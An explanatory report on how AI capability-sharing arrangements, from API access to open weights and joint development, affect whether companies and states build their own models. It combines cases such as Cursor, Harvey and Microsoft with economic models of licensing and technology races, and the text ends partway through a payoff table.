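# Does Sharing AI Capabilities Reduce or Increase Independent Development?

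## What AI developers share and what counts as building independently

A company that wants to build a product on a large AI model can train its own or rent one. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) takes enormous computing power and staff with rare skills, and few companies do it. Most of the others pay a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic for each use. Once a company can rent a model that is good enough for its product, it must decide whether to keep training its own. Governments face much the same choice when the best models belong to foreign companies.

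Cursor, which makes software for programmers, lets customers write code with models from OpenAI and Anthropic and also trains its own line of models, Composer. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) describes the in-house line as a strategic necessity, because Cursor depends on two suppliers that also sell cheap coding tools. Harvey, a legal software startup, went from renting models to building its own during 2026. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Harvey's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, fell from about 50% at the start of the year to minus 50% by June. In August Harvey released its first in-house model, and the margin turned positive again.

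Both companies started from models that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, had published for anyone to download. Capability-sharing is any arrangement in which one party lets another use, copy or learn from its AI systems or the tools for building them. In this case, it gave the companies models to build on as well as a reason not to build.

### Forms of sharing

The forms differ in how much the recipient could rebuild if the supplier vanished. Roughly, from least to most:

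- Access. The model stays on its owner's computers and the recipient sends it requests, usually through an API (a connection by which software sends requests to the model). In December 2026 OpenAI agreed to keep supplying its GPT-6 models to Cursor, which now belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX and goes by the name Grok Build, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The recipient holds no part of the model. It does hold the answers, and it can train another model on them so that the new one acquires some of the first one's abilities, which is distillation.
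- A licence to intellectual property. A contract gives the recipient rights over what the owner has made, and everything turns on what the contract covers: permission to run a finished model teaches far less than permission to read the training code. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products through 2032. OpenAI described those rights as exclusive in October 2025; since an amendment in April 2026 they no longer are.
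- Open weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run and modify the model. Thomson Reuters, the information company, takes an open-weight model and continues its training on Thomson Reuters data, as Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, reports. The licence may restrict use, and the download need not include the original training data or the skill to produce a successor.
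- Shared research tools. These are published methods, training software and datasets. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training algorithm that borrows corrections from a published method, and a trial of Cursor's training recipe on a smaller open-weight model from Alibaba.
- Joint development. Two parties pool data, staff and computers to train one model, and each learns how the other works. Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI unit, using ten times as much computing power.

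Open weights, research tools and joint development all involve transfer, meaning that the recipient gets what it needs to run, change or rebuild a system. A licence may or may not involve transfer. These forms of sharing can be ranked only roughly by how much they give the recipient, because a licence that includes weights, code and research gives more than a download of the weights alone, and a published method is of little use to a company that cannot afford the computers to try it.

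In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish between sharing access to finished systems, sharing the resources for development (such as computing power, staff training, datasets and information about how to train a model), and sharing the financial proceeds of AI. Money leaves the recipient the most freedom, but it may do little for a country that wants to take part in AI development.

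### Three measures of independent development

Independent development means building a comparable system oneself. One can measure it by whether a party has a programme at all, how much money or computing power it puts into that programme, or how much of the model it trains without starting from anyone else's weights. These measures can give very different results, as they do for Composer 2, which Cursor released in March 2026.

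Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a vast collection. In post-training, the developer adapts it to its intended use, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward for success adjusts its weights. For Composer 2, Cursor compared candidate base models on internal tests and chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters (roughly, weights). Cursor continued the pretraining on a large dataset that was mostly code, then ran large-scale reinforcement learning on programming tasks that imitate sessions in its own product. It also trained a set of extra layers from scratch, which predict several tokens (fragments of words) ahead so that the model runs faster.

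Cursor clearly has its own programme, with a research team and a benchmark. Its spending also looks substantial. A Cursor employee told users that about a quarter of the pretraining came from the base model and that Cursor did the rest, The Decoder reported. The next version, Composer 2.5, starts from the same Kimi weights, and Cursor says that 85 percent of the compute budget went on additional training and reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder. Yet if the test is how much of the model Cursor trained from scratch, the answer is close to none.

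The percentages come from Cursor, which has an interest in a high figure. They also leave out the work Moonshot did before it released Kimi K2.5, which included choosing the design and the data and presumably paying for experiments that failed. Composer 2 is still more than a relabelled Kimi. It scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, against 44.2 for its predecessor, 58.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking. On that test, it is comparable to the Anthropic and OpenAI models at coding. It may not be comparable at other tasks, since Cursor specialised it entirely in coding.

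Outsiders may not know whether a developer built its model independently or on another developer's technology. Cursor's launch post for Composer 2 on 19 March did not mention that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi, an omission that a co-founder later called "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Anyone who counted in-house models from launch announcements that day would have included Composer 2.

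Microsoft is easier to classify. It released seven in-house models while it held its licence from OpenAI, and HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* describes one of them as trained from scratch. Microsoft therefore has its own development programme, and at least one of its models was not built from another company's weights. Many companies are more like Cursor. Lorica names C3 AI, ByteDance, Cisco and Reddit as exploring variations on the Thomson Reuters approach, and a study that sorts companies into "builds" and "does not build" has to place them in one category or the other.

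### Substitution, enabling and the risk of withdrawal

Sharing AI capabilities can change a developer's decision to build its own system in two ways. The substitution effect reduces the gain from building, because the shared system already does the job and a second one adds less. The enabling effect reduces the cost of building, because sharing supplies knowledge, tools or training data. Economists have formal models of such choices, but a few invented numbers are enough to illustrate how the two effects work.

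The terms on which a supplier shares a model can affect whether another company builds its own. Suppose a company's own model would be worth 100 and cost 60 to build, and its next best option is worth 20. Its own model would be worth 80 more than that option, which exceeds the cost, so the company builds. If a supplier then offers access to a model, worth 70 to the company after fees, the gain from building drops to 30 and the company no longer builds. If the supplier instead publishes the model's weights, the company can still get the 70 by using the model unchanged, but suppose that starting from those weights also cuts the cost of building its own model from 60 to 20. The gain of 30 now exceeds the cost, so the company builds.

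Withdrawal risk is the chance that the supplier, or its government, ends or restricts access. If that chance is *p* and the company falls back to 20 when it happens, access is worth 70 − 50*p* on average, and the gain from building is 30 + 50*p*. If building costs 60, the company builds when *p* is above 0.6. A cautious company would build at a lower *p*, and so would one whose customers depend on the rented model, because its fallback would be worse than 20. Weights that a company has already downloaded carry much less of this risk, though the developer may decline to publish the next version.

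Replacing a lost model can take weeks of engineering. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports an October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model inside a working system in the past year while keeping the surrounding application. Of those, 70% said the swap took a few weeks or more of extra engineering, including 36% who said it took more than a month, and 13% found it close to effortless. The question covered replacements for any reason, whereas a company that loses its supplier can't choose when to switch. When OpenAI planned to end Cursor's access after the SpaceX takeover, it gave 76 days' notice, the most the contract provided for (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*). OpenAI has since reversed the decision.

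Even when access is not withdrawn, a rented model is a poor replacement for one's own if the work depends on material absent from its training data. One example is the proprietary programming system of C3 AI, a business software company. Lorica reports that an approach that only looked up the relevant documents passed 11 percent of C3 AI's internal coding tests, while frontier models with agents and tools passed about 60 percent but took roughly two minutes per response.

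Access to another developer's model can first substitute for a company's own development and later enable it, so the effect an observer sees depends on when they look. Canva, which makes design software, starts a new feature with a third-party model if a good one exists, and watches how people use it. If the feature attracts millions of users, the third-party model becomes expensive and Canva trains a smaller one for that task, as its head of AI research explained in TechRadar's *Why doesn't Canva just use GPT, Claude, Gemini...?*. Access lowers Canva's development costs by showing it which models are worth training, which has little to do with the third-party model's inner workings.

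The same effects matter more among states. Clare and colleagues expect that sharing development resources could help more countries build their own AI, but that some arrangements could create dependencies that leading AI states might use to influence the recipients. Access may also make a race feel less urgent. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, suggest that an international body with advanced AI to share could soften the strategic consequences of falling behind. They call the idea speculative, and it is based on reasoning about incentives, not on an observed case.

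### What the sharer stands to gain and lose

A developer that shares its capabilities collects fees, which can fund its next model, and may discourage customers from becoming competitors. But it may also lose its lead, because customers can distil its outputs. Ho and colleagues note that companies may restrict API access to prevent imitation, but that widely deployed models may be hard to protect. OpenAI's new agreement with SpaceX includes stronger protections over the use of both the models and their outputs. Sharing can also take resources the developer needs for its own work. Clare and colleagues warn that spreading key development resources more widely could slow progress at the frontier. Selling access doesn't spread those resources in the same way, although serving customers' requests still takes computing capacity.

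How these considerations balance depends on how far ahead the sharer is. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, a commentary from July 2026, argues that a developer with a long lead does best to sell access at a high markup, whereas one with a narrow lead may prefer to keep its best model and build products that rivals cannot match. The idea of withholding the best model is conjecture. Doing so would probably eliminate the developer's API revenue, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disavowed the idea that same week. A developer of open weights has different reasons to share. Cursor's Composer 2, a competing model, gave Moonshot publicity for its own model, Kimi. In a public statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor on Composer 2 and said that Cursor used Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership.

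### The missing comparison case

Whether sharing reduces or increases independent development is harder to settle because we can see what a company did with the access it had, but not what it would have done without it. Even a detailed record of what the company did can't show us that.

Several things changed in the months when Harvey went from renting models to building its own from Kimi K3, so it is hard to tell how much the open weights contributed to the switch. Constantin reports that Harvey's token usage rose twentyfold over the year and that customer use spiked after a March update to its AI agents, at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic were charging enterprises for usage on top of subscriptions. Investors were also paying for startups to make this move. Without Kimi K3, Harvey might have started from another open model, or raised its prices and kept renting. Its margin recovered after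 it adopted the new model, but also after it made other changes in how it used AI. Harvey still depends on at least one other developer, since Anthropic told investors that Harvey relies on its Opus model for the hardest tasks.

Comparing many companies does not remove the problem, because those with weak programmes are the most likely to seek access. Suppose 50 companies have strong research teams and 50 have weak ones, and that 80% of the strong companies and 20% of the weak ones will train their own models whether or not they buy access. If 10 strong companies and 40 weak ones buy access, 32% of the buyers will train their own models, compared with 68% of the rest. A reader could wrongly conclude that access cut independent development by more than half, although it had no effect in this example.

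With open weights, the error can run the other way, because companies that have already decided to build are the most likely to download them. Better evidence comes from changes in access that are unrelated to the recipient's own plans, such as a supplier's sudden refusal or a new government rule. Even these changes rarely isolate the effect of access. OpenAI planned to cut off Cursor because Cursor changed owners, but the new owner also had one of the world's largest AI data centres. If Cursor now trains more of its own models, the reason could be either the planned cut-off or access to the new owner's computing power.

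## Economic theory of licensing and the licensee's own research

Long before AI companies sold access to their models, economists asked when a firm will license another firm's technology and when it will develop its own. Most of their answers come from mathematical analyses of two or three firms that compete for the same customers. These analyses can show that an effect is possible and what it depends on, but not how large it is in a real industry.

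### Renting or building

In a hypothetical example, a licensee has access to an AI model worth *V* = 100 a year to it. Access costs *p* = 30 a year, while a programme to build an equally good model costs *F* = 60 a year. Access ends in a given year with probability *q*, in which case the licensee saves the fee but has no model.

Relying on access pays (1 − *q*)(*V* − *p*) on average, which is 70(1 − *q*). Building pays *V* − *F*, or 40, whatever the supplier does. Building is therefore the better choice when

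*q* > (*F* − *p*)/(*V* − *p*) = 30/70 ≈ 0.43.

If nobody offered access, the company would build, since 40 is better than nothing. With access on offer, it builds only if the chance of losing it is above 43%. (The earlier example with similar numbers had a threshold of 0.6, because the company there could fall back on something worth 20.)

Sharing may also make building cheaper, perhaps because the company's engineers learn from the supplier how to train a model. If *F* drops from 60 to 40, the threshold falls to 10/70, or about 0.14, and a company facing a 25% chance of withdrawal would switch from renting to building. If *F* fell below the price of access, the company would build even if it saw no risk of withdrawal.

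A company can also rent and keep a smaller programme as a backup. Suppose a team costing 10 a year could supply a model worth 50 if access ended. Renting with this backup pays 70(1 − *q*) + 50*q* − 10, or 60 − 20*q*. This beats renting alone when *q* is above 0.2, and beats the full programme at any *q* below 1. A moderate withdrawal risk may therefore lead to a small programme, which counts as independent development if the measure is whether a programme exists, but hardly counts if the measure is its size. The example ignores the time it takes to build a model and any value a government might place on having a national one for its own sake.

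The fixed price is another simplification. A supplier who knows the customer's costs can charge up to the price at which the customer would rather build. At *q* = 0.1, that limit is about 56 a year if *F* is 60 and about 33 if *F* is 40. When sharing makes building cheaper, the supplier may therefore cut its price enough to keep the customer from building a new model.

### Licensing to discourage a rival's research

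A supplier may offer a licence to stop a rival from doing research. Gallini (1984), in *Deterrence by market sharing*, argued that an established firm may license its technology to a potential competitor, giving up part of its market so that the competitor has less to gain from inventing something better.

A licence can reduce the licensee's incentive to invent, by a logic close to what economists call the replacement effect, which Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. An established firm gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, because the invention replaces profits the firm already earns. A newcomer with a licence also has profits to replace, so it gains less from its own invention than it would without the licence.

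A hypothetical example illustrates why a rival might willingly accept a licence meant to keep it from competing. An established firm earns 60 while it has the market to itself. A rival can spend 20 on research with an even chance of producing a better product, which would be worth 50 to the rival and leave the established firm with nothing. The research returns 25 on average, so the rival goes ahead, and the established firm can expect to earn 30. If the established firm instead offers a licence that leaves 40 for itself and 15 for the rival, a successful invention would add only 35 to the rival's earnings. The average return on the research would then be 17.5, less than its cost of 20, so the rival stops. Both firms are better off, because the rival gets 15 instead of an expected 5 and the established firm gets 40 instead of an expected 30.

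The choice of licensee can serve a similar purpose. Spiegel (2008), in *Licensing interim R&D knowledge*, describes an analysis by Rockett in which an established firm licenses to a weak entrant to keep out a stronger one.

The effect of licensing on research also depends on how far behind the licensee is. Gallini and Winter (1985), in *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation*, studied two firms that can license production methods to each other. They found that licensing encourages research when the firms start with similar costs and discourages it when their costs are far apart. They distinguish a licence that prevents inefficient research spending from one that replaces an inefficient production method after the research is done. A plausible reading is that a firm with very high costs has the most reason to look for a better method, and loses much of that reason if it can license one. Two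 firms with similar costs may each expect to sell the other a licence if they make the next advance, which increases the reward for research.

If the result carries over to AI, access would be more likely to end the programme of a company far behind the frontier than that of a close competitor. But Choi (1995), in *A Dynamic Analysis of Licensing*, points out that Gallini's result assumes a firm's current technology has no effect on its ability to innovate. A licence may instead teach the licensee how to make the next advance. In the example above, raising the rival's chance of success from 50% to 60% would be enough to undo the deterrence. The research would then return 21 on average, more than its cost, so the rival would accept the licence and continue its research. The established firm could then expect only 16, and would have done better not to grant the licence.

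Choi's objection seems stronger for transfer than for access, because access teaches a customer little about training a model unless the customer uses distillation. Gallini's argument therefore fits access better than transfer.

### Why a licensee may keep doing research

A company that would rather license a technology than build it may still want to be able to build it. In *Incumbency and R&D Incentives*, Gans and Stern (2000) considered a newcomer with an invention and an established firm that could license the invention or buy the newcomer. Both gain from a deal because one monopoly earns more than two competitors combined, but they have to agree on a price. The established firm will pay less if it can credibly threaten to imitate the invention during the negotiations, so it has a reason to develop research capability even if it doesn't want a second product.

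The fees in the renting example indicate roughly what such capability could be worth. At a 10% chance of withdrawal, reducing the cost of the customer's own programme from 60 to 40 lowered the highest fee the supplier could charge from about 56 to about 33. Because the customer pays the fee only while access lasts, the lower fee saves it 20 a year on average. If the supplier charges as much as it can, the customer could therefore spend any amount less than 20 a year on the necessary staff and preparation and still gain, even if it never trains the full model.

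Gans and Stern also found that the established firm's response to the newcomer's research depends on the expected fee. If the fee is low enough, the established firm treats that research as a substitute for its own and does less when the newcomer does more. In patent races without licensing, the usual prediction is instead that each firm does more research when its rival does more. A low expected fee therefore discourages independent development here, for much the same reason as in the renting example, while the prospect of a hard negotiation encourages it.

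This makes it hard to infer a licensee's motives from the existence of an in-house AI programme. Microsoft, for example, released its own models while it held a licence from OpenAI. It may have wanted to replace OpenAI's models, negotiate better terms for them, or both.

A company may also need researchers to use what others share. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, assumed that firms do research partly to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. They showed that spillovers, the benefits of research that flow to other firms without payment, may increase research across an industry, because firms have to invest in their ability to learn from others. The traditional view was that spillovers reduce research because inventors cannot keep the full return. Their regressions supported the broader claim that the ease and character of learning affect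 how research spending responds to other conditions, such as how well firms can protect their inventions.

In a second invented example, a research team costs 30 and produces inventions worth 20, so a company working in isolation would not hire it. Then other developers publish methods that are worth 40 to a company with a research team but only 5 to one without. The team now brings in an extra 55 (20 from its own inventions and 35 from better use of the published methods), which is more than its cost, so the company hires it.

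How much this matters for AI depends on what skills the recipient needs. An API is designed for ordinary software engineers, so it gives a company little reason to hire people who can train models. Open weights and published training methods give it more reason, but a team hired to adapt other people's models may never train one from scratch. Cohen and Levinthal's argument can therefore explain why sharing increases research spending and staff, but it doesn't settle whether sharing leads to more independently built models.

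### Joint research

The effect of joint research depends heavily on how much each firm would have learned from the other anyway. The standard analysis is by d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two firms first choose how much research to do and then compete by choosing how much to produce. Firm *i* has a cost per unit of

*A* − *x*ᵢ − *βx*ⱼ,

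where *A* is the cost without any research, *x*ᵢ is the firm's own research and *x*ⱼ is its rival's. The spillover *β* is a number between 0 and 1. At 0.2, a piece of research that saves the firm that did it 10 per unit saves the other firm 2. Research costs *γx*²/2, so each further step is more expensive than the last. The price of the product is *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is the total quantity both firms sell.

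Working backwards from the production stage, the quantity that firm *i* sells is

*q*ᵢ = [(*a* − *A*) + (2 − *β*)*x*ᵢ + (2*β* − 1)*x*ⱼ] / 3*b*.

The term that matters for cooperation is (2*β* − 1)*x*ⱼ, the effect of the rival's research on firm *i*. When *β* is below 0.5, this term is negative because the rival's research lowers the rival's costs so much more than firm *i*'s that firm *i* loses sales. When *β* is above 0.5, firm *i* gains from the rival's research. A firm deciding alone ignores how its research affects the other firm. Two firms that set their research together to maximise joint profit take this effect into account, so they do less research than they would separately if it mostly hurts the other firm, and more if it helps.

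Each firm's research is

- (*a* − *A*)(2 − *β*) / [4.5*bγ* − (2 − *β*)(1 + *β*)] if they decide separately, and
- (*a* − *A*)(1 + *β*) / [4.5*bγ* − (1 + *β*)²] if they decide jointly.

Cooperation raises research when *β* is above 0.5, reduces it when *β* is below 0.5, and makes no difference at 0.5. The table gives results for one set of invented values (*a* − *A* = 10, *b* = 1 and *γ* = 2).

| Spillover *β* | Research per firm, deciding separately | Research per firm, deciding jointly |
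|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.63 | 1.59 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| 0.8 | 1.75 | 3.13 |

At a spillover of 0.2, cooperation cuts each firm's research by about 40%. At 0.8 it increases it by nearly 80%.

The middle column also applies to sharing without a joint plan. If two developers learn more from each other, so that *β* rises from 0.2 to 0.8, but each still decides alone how much research to do, each does a third less. Both become less independent, but their unit costs fall by as much as before because each gets more from the other's work.

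Cooperation here means only that the firms agree on how much research to do. A joint project would probably also increase how much they learn from each other. In a correction to their paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) note that spillovers are higher between members of an agreement and could reach 1 in integrated laboratories. With the values in the table, moving from separate research at *β* = 0.2 to joint decisions at *β* = 1 would raise research per firm from 2.63 to 4. They also expect larger spillovers from general research than from specific development work, and from standardised products than from differentiated ones. Two AI developers that cooperate on basic training methods are therefore more likely to have spillovers above the 0.5 threshold than two that cooperate on a particular product, although *β* cannot be determined from a contract.

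If the firms also stop competing in the product market, each does more research than if they cooperated only on research, because they keep more of the benefit. They do more research than firms that don't cooperate at all when *β* is above about 0.41. They may also sell less, so the extra research doesn't necessarily benefit customers.

All these results concern the amount of research, not whether the partners can still work alone. In the formula, each firm does its own research even when the firms coordinate, whereas partners in an AI project may put their staff and computers into a single model. The original analysis also ignores a firm's ability to learn, since *β* is the same however much research the firm does. Leahy and Neary (2007) instead assumed that a firm's own research increases its ability to absorb its rival's.

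*The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* comes closer to describing a partnership whose members also run their own programmes. It models two firms that do joint and separate research at the same time, and finds that the two kinds reinforce each other. Information exchanged in the joint project also helps with the separate work. When the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, joint research makes up between 20% and 80% of the total, and its share rises with spillovers and information sharing. A joint project can therefore take a growing share of a firm's research without replacing the rest.

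### Licence income against lost profit

The licensor has to weigh the fee against the profit it loses by helping a competitor. Arora and Fosfuri (1999), in *Licensing the Market for Technology*, call these the revenue effect and the rent dissipation effect. If there are *N* producers and each earns π(*N*), a licensor that can collect all of its licensee's profit as a fee gains

2π(*N* + 1) − π(*N*)

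by bringing in one more.

A monopolist usually earns less if it licenses a competitor. In a textbook market where identical firms choose how much to produce, a monopolist that earns 100 alone would earn about 44 after licensing, and so would its licensee. Even if the monopolist took the licensee's entire profit as a fee, it would earn about 89 in total.

The result changes if two firms, each earning 44, already have technologies that can replace each other. If one of them licenses to a newcomer, all three producers earn 25, and the licensor collects 50 in total. Its gain comes at the expense of the other established firm, whose earnings fall from 44 to 25. If that firm responds by licensing to another newcomer, the four producers earn 16 each, and each licensor ends up with 32. Both firms had a reason to license, but they would have been better off if neither had. Arora and Fosfuri therefore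 suggest that technology holders might want to collude to restrict licensing.

In Arora and Fosfuri's analysis, licensing is also more attractive when competing products are similar, because more of the lost profit then falls on other producers. Their analysis would therefore favour licensing when an AI developer has only a narrow lead, since other suppliers have close substitutes. The Big Technology commentary suggested instead that such a developer might keep its best model to itself. The two views differ partly because Arora and Fosfuri count mainly lost sales, whereas an AI developer may also worry that its customer will build the next model first.

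Competition between suppliers makes renting safer for the recipient company. If one of two equally good suppliers withdraws, the company can switch to the other with some engineering work. The risk of withdrawal is therefore a weaker reason to build its own AI, unless a government rule could cut off both suppliers at once.

Spiegel models a firm that risks its technical lead by licensing. Three firms are trying to develop the same technology, and the one with the best chance can license its unfinished knowledge to the others. A firm that succeeds alone earns a profit of 1, but if two or more succeed, competition drives their profits to zero. Licensing gives the licensee the same chance of success as the leader. The license is therefore valuable if the leader fails, but destroys value if both succeed.

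Suppose the firms' chances of success are 40%, 20% and 10%. Without a licence, the leader's expected profit is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288. If it gives the second firm an exclusive licence, its expected market profit falls to 0.216, but under Spiegel's formula it can charge a fee of 0.144, for a total of 0.36. The fee is higher because the second firm knows that the third could get the licence instead. If the leader's chance of success were 80%, the same licence would give it a total of only 0.28, compared with 0.576 without it. So the leader shares its knowledge when it has a moderate amount to offer, but not when it is almost certain to succeed.

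In the example, the licence has an enabling effect: the licensee's own chance of success doubles from 20% to 40%, and it remains in the contest. The leader profits from selling the licence. Spiegel found an exception when the leader can hand over only part of what it knows. A leader close enough to success sells both rivals licences containing as little knowledge as possible, and each accepts for fear that the other would otherwise get everything. A signed licence is therefore poor evidence that the licensee received any useful knowledge.

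### Sharing as rivals near the market

A leader's willingness to share may also change during a project. *Optimal Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of Research and Development* (Erkal and Minehart, 2008) models research as a series of equally difficult steps that each of two firms must complete before it can sell anything. After each success, the firm that is ahead can license the step to the other for a fee, and the firms do this whenever it increases their combined profit.

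Near the end of the project, one firm has finished and the other has one step to go. If the leader shares, each earns a competitor's profit πᴰ. If it does not, the leader earns a monopoly profit πᴹ for a while and the laggard keeps spending *c* on research. They share if

2πᴰ > πᴹ − *c*.

With πᴰ = 1, πᴹ = 3 and *c* = 0.5, the left side is 2 and the right side is 2.5, so the leader keeps the last step to itself.

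At the start of a two-step project, when one firm has completed a single step, the laggard might still finish first. If it does, sharing will have brought the monopoly profit forward and saved research costs. When the firms expect not to share the last step, the condition for sharing the first is

*w*(πᴹ + *c*) + (1 − *w*)(2πᴰ − πᴹ + *c*) > 0,

where *w* is the weight on the laggard finishing first. It depends on how quickly the firms make progress and how much they discount later profits. With the values that Erkal and Minehart use for an illustration, *w* is about 0.34. The expression then comes to roughly 0.86, so the same two firms that refuse to share the last step do share the first.

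Erkal and Minehart prove that, as long as the lagging firm never gives up, firms that share late in a project also share at the corresponding earlier point. If they stop sharing, they do so as they get close to bringing a product to market. If this applies to AI, developers would publish or license early research more readily than work that is about to become a product.

The pattern can reverse if competition is so intense that the laggard may give up. Early on, the laggard still has most of its costs ahead, so a refusal to share may drive it out and leave the leader with a permanent monopoly. Later, the laggard has little left to spend and will probably finish anyway, so the leader gains less from refusing. In an earlier version of the paper, Erkal and Minehart (2007) also found that firms have more incentive to share as the gap between them narrows.

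This is almost the opposite of Gallini's case, in which a licence persuades the rival to stop its research. In Erkal and Minehart's model, the rival gives up because it has no licence, and would have continued its research if it had received one. The outcomes differ because Gallini's licence gives the rival something it can sell, while Erkal and Minehart's gives it an intermediate result that is worth nothing until the rival completes the project.

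The analysis assumes that each firm can see the other's progress, and that no knowledge passes between them unless they agree to share it. Neither is quite true of AI developers, who keep some of their progress secret and can learn from each other's released models. AI development also has no agreed final step. The firms in the analysis care only about profit, whereas models of technology races with catastrophic risk also include the danger that hurrying creates for everyone.

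### Grant-back clauses

A licensor that fears being overtaken by its licensee can ask for a grant-back clause, which requires the licensee to share any improvements it makes to the licensed technology. Choi cites a 1983 study in which 43% of licensing agreements had one. Licensees may do less research if they have to share the results, but Choi found that this is not the clause's only effect.

In Choi's analysis, the licensor has a core technology and an inferior peripheral one, and only the core technology would allow the licensee to develop the next product. Choi shows that the risk of losing the next market doesn't by itself explain why a licensor would withhold the core technology, because the licensee would be willing to pay more for a chance of winning that market. If a contract could specify exactly what the licensor must hand over, the licensor would always transfer the core technology,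 because a larger fee would make up for its expected loss.

Much of the core technology is know-how that a court cannot easily identify, so once the fee has arrived, the licensor is tempted to deliver only the peripheral technology. Royalties on each unit sold reduce this temptation, because a licensee with better technology sells more. The licensor gains from transferring the core technology only if the extra royalties at least equal its expected loss in the next market. That loss is *θV*, where *V* is the value of the next product and *θ* is the probability that the licensee develops it first. But royalties also raise the licensee's costs, and the licensor may find the necessary rate too expensive. A licensee that is more capable of developing the next product is therefore less likely to receive the core technology.

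A grant-back clause lowers the loss because the licensor can use the licensee's invention in its own market. If the next product is worth 50 in each firm's market and *θ* is 0.3, the extra royalties need to reach only 15 instead of 30. Some licensors that would otherwise withhold the core technology will now transfer it.

The clause does weaken the licensee's incentive to develop the new product. If only the licensee succeeds, it would normally win both markets, but with the clause it wins only its own. The table applies Choi's formulas to a product worth 100 in total, with a development cost equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 200.

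| What the licensee gets | Its chance of developing the product | The licensor's chance | Expected joint value after research costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core technology, no grant-back | 40% | 40% | 32.0 |
| Core technology with grant-back | 25% | 37.5% | 32.8 |
| Peripheral technology | 0% | 50% | 25.0 |

If the licensor would have transferred the core technology anyway, the clause cuts the licensee's chance of developing the new product from 40% to 25%. The firms' joint value still rises slightly because they waste less on duplicate research. Choi found that the clause raises joint value if the highest possible development cost is below about 2.5 times the value of the product. For harder projects, the clause reduces joint value because a second independent attempt is worth more than the money it might waste.

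If the licensor would otherwise have handed over only the peripheral technology, the clause increases the licensee's chance from zero to 25%. Choi assumes the zero for simplicity, and it is probably too pessimistic for AI. A company that cannot get one developer's core technology may be able to start from another's open weights, in which case the clause adds less to its chances than the table shows.

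## Game-theoretic models of sharing in a technology race

Besides losing profit, a government or company racing to build a very powerful AI system may be dominated by a rival that finishes first, and any competitor that hurries may cause an accident that harms everyone. Some game theorists have included these dangers in models of technology races. In these models, a leader may share technology to get its rivals to slow down, as the established firm does in Gallini's analysis, but it does so to avoid disaster as well as to protect its position.

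As with the licensing models, the numbers are illustrations, not measurements.

### A deal to stay out of the race

Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) models two states competing to build transformative AI, meaning a breakthrough big enough to settle the race. The leader shares part of its technology and the laggard gives up its own attempt in return, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers help with nuclear energy to countries that renounce nuclear weapons. The paper is a preliminary draft, and some of its results come from numerical computation rather than proof.

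Both states have a stock of basic AI knowledge, measured in discoveries, and the leader starts one or more discoveries ahead. In each period of the game:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability *ν*. With probability *φ* it also causes a failure, such as an accident, which costs each state *λ*.
3. A discovery that goes beyond what either state knew before turns out to be transformative AI with probability *θ*, in which case the race ends.
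4. If the race goes on, the state that is ahead decides how many discoveries to pass to the other.

A discovery is worth *α*/2 per period to each state if both have it. If only the leader has it, the leader gets *α* and the laggard gets nothing. Once the race is over, the winner gains *τ* in every period and the other state loses *κ*. A payoff in the next period counts *δ* times as much as the same payoff now.

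Under the deal, the laggard does no research, and the leader passes on one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps transformative AI for itself. If the laggard does any research, or the leader makes a discovery and shares nothing, the sharing stops for good and both states do what they would have done without a deal, which in the cases that matter here is to race.

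Both states could gain from this. The leader is certain to win. The laggard gains knowledge as fast, on average, as it would through its own research, but at no cost. Failures also become rarer, because only one state does research and it has already tested the discoveries it passes on.

In Stafford and Trager's example, research leads to a discovery in 40% of periods (*ν* = 0.4), and one new discovery in ten is transformative (*θ* = 0.1). A state that does research causes failures that lower each side's payoff by an average of 0.25 per period (*λφ*). An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 (*α*). Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 4 per period (*κ*), while winning raises it by only 1 (*τ*). The discount factor *δ* is 0.95.

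If the laggard accepts the deal, it expects to lose 0.25 per period from the leader's failures. Each period, it has a 36% chance of receiving a discovery worth 0.45 in every later period, or 8.55 in total after discounting. It also has a 4% chance of losing the race, which would reduce its payoff by 76 in total. Its expected payoff is therefore −0.25 + 3.08 − 3.04 = −0.21 per period, or about −2.4 over the expected life of the deal, so it accepts only if racing would be worse.

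How much worse depends on the gap. The table compares the model's payoffs for each side's options, excluding what each state already earns from earlier discoveries. The leader's figures apply just after it makes a discovery, when it must decide whether to share.

| Gap | Laggard accepts | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader keeps its discovery and races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 46.2 | 42.9 |
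| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 46.2 | 45.3 |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 46.2 | 46.7 |

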